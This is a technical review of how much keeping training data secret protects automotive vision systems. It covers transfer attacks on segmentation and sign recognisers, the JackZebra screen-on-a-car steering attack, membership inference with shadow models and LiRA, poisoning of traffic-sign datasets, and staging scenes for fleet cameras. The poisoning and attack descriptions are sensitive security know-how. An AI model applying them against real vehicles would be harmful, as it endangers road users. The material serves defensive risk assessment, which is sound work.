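An older experiment found poor transfer even between networks with the same architecture. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, trained three such networks from different initial weights, then perturbed images to make one network output a label map in the shape of the cartoon character Hello Kitty. The attacks gave at least 96% of pixels the intended label on the network they targeted, but barely transferred to the other two. Attacks on image classifiers built on the same architectures did transfer well, so the segmentation task itself seems to make transfer harder. The attacks' goal was also very demanding, since a perturbed image could cause many errors in another network without producing the Hello Kitty shape.

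*The Outline of Deception* attacks sign classifiers with patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign, and reports that the patches transfer very well between four network architectures. Its comparisons with other attacks use a single sign dataset, TSRD. If all four networks were trained on TSRD, as is common in such tests, the reported transfer was again measured for an attacker with the full training data. The paper claims only that printed patches photographed outdoors keep some ability to transfer.

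### When the training set differs but the network does not

In the car tests, the surrogate and victim are trained on different datasets, for example GTSRB and whatever the manufacturer used, but nearly everything else also differs. To isolate the effect of data, the two models should have the same architecture and different training sets.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that an attack called DAG transfers well only when the victim is the same network trained on a different dataset, and transfers poorly to other architectures. Their own experiments also show poor transfer between architectures. In one example, a perturbation made on the network DeepLabv3 ruined that network's output for a Cityscapes image but failed against the closely related DeepLabv3+. Knowing a segmentation network's architecture may therefore help an attacker more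 than having its training images.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Xiao and colleagues, who also used DAG and found almost no transfer between networks with the same architecture. One possible reason is that the studies measured success differently. Making the victim's output wrong is much easier than making it show a chosen picture, such as Hello Kitty. Another is that networks fine-tuned from the same public backbone can share weaknesses, whereas Xiao and colleagues deliberately started from different weights. If the second explanation is right, an attacker may gain more from knowing the victim's pretrained backbone than from knowing the street scenes it was trained on.

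A researcher could directly test the effect of training data by training one architecture on Cityscapes and again on BDD100K, the American dashcam collection. The researcher would then compare how well attacks transfer between these two networks with how well they transfer between two networks trained on Cityscapes. Xiao and colleagues used both datasets, but their main transfer test did not measure transfer from one to the other. Metzen and colleagues changed the dataset but not the network, and Richards and colleagues did not use driving images.

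In the same test with signs from two countries, poor transfer could come from the unfamiliar images or from sign classes that one country lacks. Comparing only the signs that both countries share, such as the stop sign, would separate the two causes.

### Attacks that depend little on training data

Transfer attacks are unreliable because the attacker has to predict how an unknown network will respond. An attacker who can watch the response and adjust the attack has less need to predict it. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses this feedback, JackZebra, on systems that drive mainly by camera. The attacker's car drives in front of the victim with a screen on its rear. The screen shows patches that influence the victim's steering and gradually lead it to a destination the attacker chooses.

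The attacker prepares the patches in advance from a map and street-view images of the target city. None of these images needs to come from the victim's training set. During the drive, a camera on the attacker's car observes the victim, and the attacker's system switches to another patch if the victim does not turn as intended. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also tested it on DonkeyCar, a small model car.

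Sun and colleagues define one attacker who has the victim model's weights or a model that behaves similarly, and another who has no access to the model and relies on transfer. For the second attacker, the surrogate's training data could still matter. The result therefore does not mean that an attacker needs only street-view images. In the simulator, the attacker's scenes and the victim's camera images presumably came from the same software, so they matched more closely than street-view photographs would match images from a real car's camera.

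Other attacks interfere with the light that reaches the camera. *The Outline of Deception* lists earlier attacks on traffic signs that use shadows, neon light and reflections, and *The Spectrum Strikes Back* uses infrared light. An infrared attack can work only if the camera registers infrared light. The attacker can find this out from the hardware, but the training images would be of little help. The training data may matter if the attacker wants the network to read a particular wrong sign, because the pattern of light then has to suit the network. *The Outline of Deception* also notes that optical attacks need special equipment and suitable lighting, and are much less effective against defences that look for their optical traces.

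An attacker may also remove or fake the visual cues that any driving network would need. Morgulis and colleagues describe a 2019 study of a Tesla by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which found that the car could miss a lane marking that had been heavily blurred. The lab also found that stickers on the road could make the car detect a false lane, although it had not yet shown this in real driving. A network trained on almost any collection of road images would have trouble detecting a blurred line, so access to the manufacturer's own collection would help an attacker little.

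The memory test by Wang and colleagues shows that an outsider may need very little to make a car display the wrong information. They showed three cars an ordinary speed-limit sign for as little as one second, and up to a minute later the cars still displayed that limit as they passed the spot where the sign had been. The recogniser read a real sign correctly, so this was not an adversarial attack, and it required no surrogate model, perturbation or images.

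## What keeping the training data secret protects

An attacker who wants a car to misread a sign can often use similar images instead of the training set. Two other kinds of attack target the training set itself. Membership inference reveals whether it contains a particular image, and poisoning changes its contents. Keeping the data secret gives a developer some protection against both, but that protection is limited.

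### Membership inference with shadow models

In membership inference, an attacker who already has an image tries to find out whether the victim model was trained on it. This can work because networks tend to be more confident on their training images than on new ones. A dataset publisher could use membership inference to check whether a carmaker had trained on its images without permission. An attacker who has downloaded a public dataset could use the same method to learn whether those images include part of the victim's training data.

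High confidence alone is weak evidence that an image was in the training data, since a clean, frontal stop sign is easy for any network. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), by Shokri and colleagues, addresses this with shadow models, surrogates that the attacker trains to learn how a network responds differently to training images than to others.

1. The attacker gathers images like the victim's and trains shadow models on some of them.
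2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training images and an equal number of other images, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs.
4. This classifier judges the victim's output for the image in question.

The attacker therefore needs surrogate data and query access, but not the training set. *ML-Leaks* (2018), by Salem and colleagues, reduces the number of shadow models to one. Its first attacker still has data from the same distribution as the victim's, as in most of the original experiments. A simpler method skips the second classifier and treats high confidence as a sign of membership. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), it is nearly as accurate as the full method.

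### Street scenes

*Segmentations-Leak* (He, Rahimian and colleagues, 2019) presented the first membership inference attacks on semantic segmentation. The attack calculates the loss at every pixel, which requires the correct label map. A classifier then looks for patterns that training images leave in this map of losses, scoring patches of the image and averaging the scores. The best version skips patches where the attacked model is very confident, such as plain road surface, because they look much the same for all images.

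Yang He and colleagues tested two attackers. The first had other images from Cityscapes and knew the victim's architecture, PSPNet. The victim had trained on 1,488 images and the shadow model on 555 different ones. The second attacker knew only the task and the classes, and trained shadow models with different architectures on BDD100K or Mapillary Vistas, two other street-scene datasets. The victims in this test had trained on all 2,975 Cityscapes training images.

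The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the attack scores a random training image higher than a random image outside the training set. Guessing gives 50%. The last column is for a simple attack that uses only the image's average loss and needs no shadow model.

| Shadow model's data | Victim | AUC, patch attack | AUC, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Cityscapes images | PSPNet | 87.1% | 74.9% |
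| BDD100K | PSPNet | 91.1% | 81.4% |
| BDD100K | UperNet | 94.9% | 72.4% |
| Mapillary Vistas | PSPNet | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| Mapillary Vistas | UperNet | 82.0% | 72.4% |

The higher figures for BDD100K do not mean that foreign data work better than Cityscapes images, and He and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests because they contain different proportions of training images. The tests also use different victim networks and different images from outside the training set. In the second test, those outside images were the official Cityscapes validation images, which come from different cities than the training images because Cordts and colleagues assigned each city entirely to one subset. The attack may therefore partly detect whether the network was trained on a city, rather than on a particular image.

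The second test shows that a poor choice of surrogate data can make the extra work pointless. With Mapillary Vistas, the patch attack on PSPNet did worse than the simple one. But the shadow model's architecture changed along with the dataset, so either change could be responsible.

Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, also attacked networks trained on Cityscapes. Their shadow model and victim model had the same architecture and settings, and were trained on separate sets of 400 images each. The attack correctly classified 85.1% of images as members or non-members, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well without the correct label maps, so an attacker may not need to annotate any images.

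Tests with such small training sets probably exaggerate the danger to a carmaker, because networks memorise more when they train on fewer images. In a test on liver scans, Chobola and colleagues increased the training sets from 500 to 900 images, and the attack's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 65.2%.

Returning only predicted labels, without probabilities, hardly protects a segmentation network. In the Cityscapes test, it lowered the attack's accuracy by less than one point. Training on random crops lowered attack accuracy to between 50% and 57%, depending on the attack, but Chobola and colleagues report that cropping makes the network less useful.

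He and colleagues found that adding random noise to the outputs stopped attackers who had trained on other datasets, and reduced segmentation quality only slightly. It did not stop the attacker with Cityscapes images, whose shadow model had the same noise. They recommend adding noise during training instead, a method called DP-SGD, which lowered their networks' segmentation quality by about one point at a low noise level. Chobola and colleagues found that DP-SGD severely damaged their segmentation. The amount of noise may explain the difference, since He and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was too weak for a tight mathematical guarantee of privacy.

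### Traffic signs

Traffic-sign classifiers seem to reveal much less. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested a leading attack on GTSRB, among other datasets. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, allows for the difficulty of each image by training many shadow models with the image and many without it. It converts each model's probability p for the correct class into a score,

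φ = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the image and another to the rest. The attacker then checks which distribution better explains the victim's score. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes that comparing likelihoods in this way is the most powerful test for any fixed rate of false alarms, provided that the two distributions are known.

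Suppose the scores average 5 for models trained with the image and 4 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the victim model gives the correct class a probability of 99.6%, its score is about 5.5. That score is 2.7 times as likely if the image was in the training set as if it wasn't, which is weak evidence. To keep false alarms to one in 1,000, the attacker must require a score of at least 7.1, and only about 1.8% of training images would reach it.

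Jebreel and colleagues trained 256 models, each on about half of GTSRB, and used each in turn as the victim and the others as shadow models. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the best version of LiRA identified 0.32% of the training images of an ordinary ResNet-18 and had an AUC of 53%. On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 15.8% of an ordinary network's training images at the same false-alarm rate. Overfitting probably explains the difference. The CIFAR-100 network's average loss was ten times as high on new images as on training images, while the GTSRB network's was only 1.4 times as high.

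The attack would correctly flag about 83 of the sign classifier's 25,900 training images and wrongly flag 26 of 25,900 other images. With nine other images for every training image, it would wrongly flag about 233, and only 26% of the images it flagged would be training images. Even these results assume a perfectly set threshold, but the attacker has to estimate it from shadow models, which Jebreel and colleagues found unreliable for networks that generalise well.

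GTSRB may also make the attack look weaker than it is. It contains 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car approached, so a random split puts images of the same sign in both the training set and the held-out set. The attacker then has to distinguish a training image from a near-duplicate that wasn't used for training. It could be easier to find out whether the developer used any image of a given sign.

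An attacker may also care more about whether the developer used a whole dataset than about single images, and can combine weak evidence from many images. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUC of 53% means that training images score on average about 0.11 standard deviations higher than other images. With 2,000 independent images from the dataset and 2,000 comparable images that the developer certainly did not use, the random error in this difference is about 0.03. The attacker could then detect the dataset's use fairly reliably, although LiRA can hardly identify individual training images. A suitable comparison group is hard to find, because images from another camera could score differently for other reasons.

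Newer membership inference attacks are stronger or need less computation. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than earlier attacks with less than 5% of the computation, by training a few models that closely imitate the victim model. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports identifying over 25% more training images than strong earlier methods at low false-alarm rates. If that gain is relative and carried over to GTSRB, the 0.32% would rise to about 0.4%.

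However accurate it is, membership inference only tests whether images the attacker already has were used in training. It may confirm that a carmaker used a public dataset, but it does not give the attacker the private images from the carmaker's test cars.

### Knowing the data and altering it

For a poisoner, reading the training set is not enough, though it can help in deciding what to change.

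Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an attack that adds a faint pattern to the training images, different for each class of sign. The pattern makes the class so easy to recognise that the network learns the pattern instead of the sign. Training appears to go very well, but signs on the road do not carry the pattern, so the network misreads them.

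The researchers used a ResNet18 and two datasets, GTSRB and a Chinese collection with 58 classes. They altered every training image and tested the network on unaltered ones.

| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Accuracy, German signs | Accuracy, Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.90% | 98.56% |
| 4 | 52.10% | 70.26% |
| 8 | 22.38% | 45.44% |
| 16 | 10.6% | 25.18% |

The attack failed when part of the training set stayed clean. Accuracy was over 90% even with 95% of the images poisoned. The GTSRB training set had 31,367 images, so about 1,570 clean ones were enough to prevent most of the damage.

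That result may overstate the protection. The training and test images add up to 39,209, the size of GTSRB's official training set, so Hapuarachchi and colleagues probably divided that set themselves. If they split it at random by image, about 24 of each sign's 30 frames went into training. The chance that at least one of the 24 stayed clean is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, so for most test images the network had probably seen a clean picture of the same sign. A split by physical sign would show whether 5% clean images is also enough for new signs.

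Secrecy hardly matters against this attack, because anyone who can alter more than 95% of a training set already has access to nearly all of it. The developer is better protected by having a small set of images whose origin is certain, or by processing the training images. Converting them to greyscale restored accuracy on GTSRB to more than 99% against the two weaker versions of the attack. Hapuarachchi and colleagues also built a detector that recognised over 99% of poisoned images, although they had trained it on examples of the same attack.

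A targeted poisoner needs to alter far less. Suciu and colleagues designed an attack called StingRay that changes the victim's answer for one chosen image and leaves its other answers mostly intact. In their image experiment, the attacker might want the victim to call a picture of a dog a cat. The attacker adds slightly altered pictures of cats to the training data, chosen so that the network represents them internally much like the dog. A person would still label them "cat", so the attacker does not need to control the labels.

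StingRay depends on the attacker's own data at every step. The attacker takes the cat pictures from it, trains a local copy of the victim on it, and uses it to check whether the poison would noticeably lower overall accuracy. An attacker who has only part of the training set may misjudge from the local copy how well the attack will work.

There is little evidence on how much of the training set a poisoner needs to know. Richards and colleagues mention a poisoning study in which the attacker knew either 70% or all of the training set, and describe it as one of the only works to consider different degrees of such knowledge. Most outsiders could expect to get less than 70%, and the comparison doesn't show what happens when a poisoner has only 5%, or only photographs from the same roads.

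### Staging scenes for a fleet to record

If a developer collects training images from customers' cars, outsiders may be able to tamper with its training set. Someone could alter a sign or stage a scene and wait for the cars to record it. Shen and colleagues' survey of attacks on automated driving classes tampering with training data among the attacks that require internal access. It cites an attack in which a roadside billboard triggers a hidden behaviour in a driving network, but the attacker has to plant that behaviour during training. An attacker who staged scenes would be trying to both plant and trigger the behaviour from the road.

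The developer's selection rules would largely determine how many staged images enter the training set. As an invented example, suppose 500 cars from the fleet pass an altered sign every day for 30 days, and the developer keeps one image per 1,000 passes. That adds 15 images to a training set of 200,000. If the developer instead looks for scenes that its current network misreads and keeps one image per ten passes, it adds 1,500, or about 0.7% of the enlarged set. A sensible method of finding difficult cases could therefore also help a poisoner.

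An attacker who gets images into the training set may still fail, because the attacker does not control the labels. If a person sees a stop sign with a misleading sticker and labels it "stop", the image trains the network to ignore the sticker, just as an adversarial training example would. If an earlier version of the network assigns the labels, however, the next version may learn its mistake.

A clean-label attack like StingRay would avoid the labelling problem, but Suciu and colleagues alter pixels directly, and on the road those alterations would have to survive printing, changing light and the car's camera. Staging would also add far too few images for the attack on German and Chinese signs, which fails when as little as 5% of the data is clean. Staging therefore seems a plausible way to add images, but they probably wouldn't do damage reliably. Uploading altered pictures to a collection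 that developers download would be simpler, and Hapuarachchi and colleagues name images from untrusted internet sources as a risk.

A developer defends against staging better by hiding how it selects and labels images than by hiding the images themselves. An attacker who knows that the developer keeps images of misread signs and labels them automatically knows what kind of scene to stage.

### Secrecy as a defence against test-time attacks

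Keeping the training set secret makes some attacks on the finished network harder. The attacker cannot repeat the training, cannot see how the developer divided signs into classes, and has to guess which rare or synthetic scenes the set includes. In the linear example, an attacker without the victim's 100 images of a rare sign could not fully match the victim's gradients, even with unlimited images of the same kind. Secrecy also makes it harder for attackers to predict whether an attack will succeed, which matters if they have only one attempt. It takes little extra work, because companies already protect such data as a commercial asset.

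Keeping the training data secret helps less when the public already knows more about the task. Richards and colleagues describe a hospital network that estimates pain from patients' faces. People seeking drugs might want to fool it, but an outsider could not easily guess its classes because there are many medical definitions and scales of pain. A sign recogniser's classes are easier to guess because traffic law defines most of them and the signs stand in public.

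The experiments with surrogate models are the main argument against relying on secrecy. Attacks transferred between networks that shared no training images, and in the radar study, using the victim's own data added only 3 to 9 percentage points. Keeping the data secret gives even less protection against an attacker who has copied the weights from a car and so needs no surrogate.

Secrecy is also hard to restore after a leak. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but replacing a stolen training set means collecting and labelling new images. At the labelling rate for Cityscapes, 2,975 new images would take about 4,500 hours. Even then, a network trained on similar new images might keep many of the old weaknesses.

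Other defences can fail if they depend on secrecy. Suciu and colleagues examined RONI, which tests how each suspicious training example affects the network's accuracy and discards those that do too much harm. It is designed for attackers who do not know the training set. The StingRay attack gets around RONI even without that knowledge, because the attacker can use other data to choose examples that each do very little harm, so a defender who checked only whether the training set had leaked would miss it.

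Some defences also make the training data less secret. Gupta and Passerone report that adversarially trained networks are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, and that they leak more as they become more robust. Hardening a sign recogniser against stickers may therefore reveal more about its training images. For road safety this is usually worthwhile, since a misread sign can cause a crash, while knowing that a certain photograph was in the training set helps an attacker only a little.

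On this evidence, a developer should keep the training set secret but not rely on that secrecy to keep a sign recogniser safe.

### How a security engineer records the assumption

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, engineers rate how feasible each attack is. In one method the standard describes, they add up points for the time, expertise, equipment and opportunity that the attack requires, and for "knowledge of the item or component". The item is the vehicle function under analysis, such as sign recognition. Engineers grade the required knowledge as public, restricted, confidential or strictly confidential, and they rate an attack as less feasible when it requires more closely guarded knowledge.

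On this scale, the rating of an attack on a neural network should reflect the knowledge the attack needs. The engineer could easily rate the confidentiality of the training set instead, but even when a manufacturer keeps that set confidential, not every attack on the network requires confidential knowledge. If a surrogate model trained on public images is good enough, the attack requires only public knowledge of the data. An attack that works only with the original training images deserves the higher grade.

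ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also covers datasets, but mainly to address whether the data and the development process produce a system that behaves safely. An assumption about what an attacker knows fits better in the cybersecurity analysis, although the safety and cybersecurity analyses may use the same test results.

### A worked example

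Suppose a manufacturer has trained a sign recogniser on 40,000 images and wants to know how much keeping those images secret protects it. The simulated attacker cannot query the recogniser or see its weights. The tester trains one surrogate model for each row of the table, changing only the source of its training images. Every surrogate has the same architecture and 40,000 labelled training images, and the tester uses the same attack method, perturbation limit and test signs for each.

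| Data knowledge | The surrogate's 40,000 training images | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data | The recogniser's own training set | Success when the attacker has all the data but not the weights |
| Partial training data | 8,000 random images from that set, topped up with held-back images | Success after a leak of one fifth of the data |
| Surrogate data, ideal | Images held back from the same collection, showing other physical signs | Success with the right cameras and labels but none of the original images |
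| Surrogate data, realistic | Public datasets and new photographs from an ordinary camera | Success for an outsider |

The difference between the first and third rows shows how much the exact images help an attacker. The difference between the third and fourth rows shows how much the manufacturer's cameras, selection rules and label scheme help in combination. If the first difference is small and the second is large, a leaked labelling manual could help an attacker more than leaked training images.

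The last row gives the lower bound on risk, because almost any attacker can get such images. If the attack fools the recogniser on 18% of the signs, the manufacturer should assume that a skilled outsider can do at least that well. The bound applies only to the attack method and conditions tested. A better method could raise it, so a result of zero would not show that the recogniser is safe. If the outsider's classes are also uncertain, the masked attack of Richards and colleagues gives a more dependable lower bound.

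An attacker could exceed the success rate in the first row. They might have the weights, and measuring that risk needs a separate white-box test. Attacks built with surrogate data can also succeed more often than those built with the original images, as happened on CIFAR-10. If the full-data surrogate fooled the recogniser on only 15% of the signs, the risk from an attacker with the full training set would still be at least 18%, because that attacker could also take photographs and reach 18% that way.

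Detecting a small difference between rows takes many test signs. With 200 independent signs, the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality is about 10 percentage points for each row, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by comparing the rows sign by sign and by training several surrogates per row from different random starting weights.

The manufacturer can then write the assumption as a statement that others can check:

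*The attacker has ordinary photographs of roads in the sales region and all public labelled sign datasets for that region. The attacker does not have the training images, the labelling rules or the weights, and cannot query the recogniser. We rate the required data knowledge as public. The supporting evidence is the test with realistic surrogate data.*

If a supplier later loses a copy of the training set, the engineer can check the first two rows to see how much the risk has changed. The statement no longer holds if someone extracts the weights from a car, and the white-box test then applies instead.
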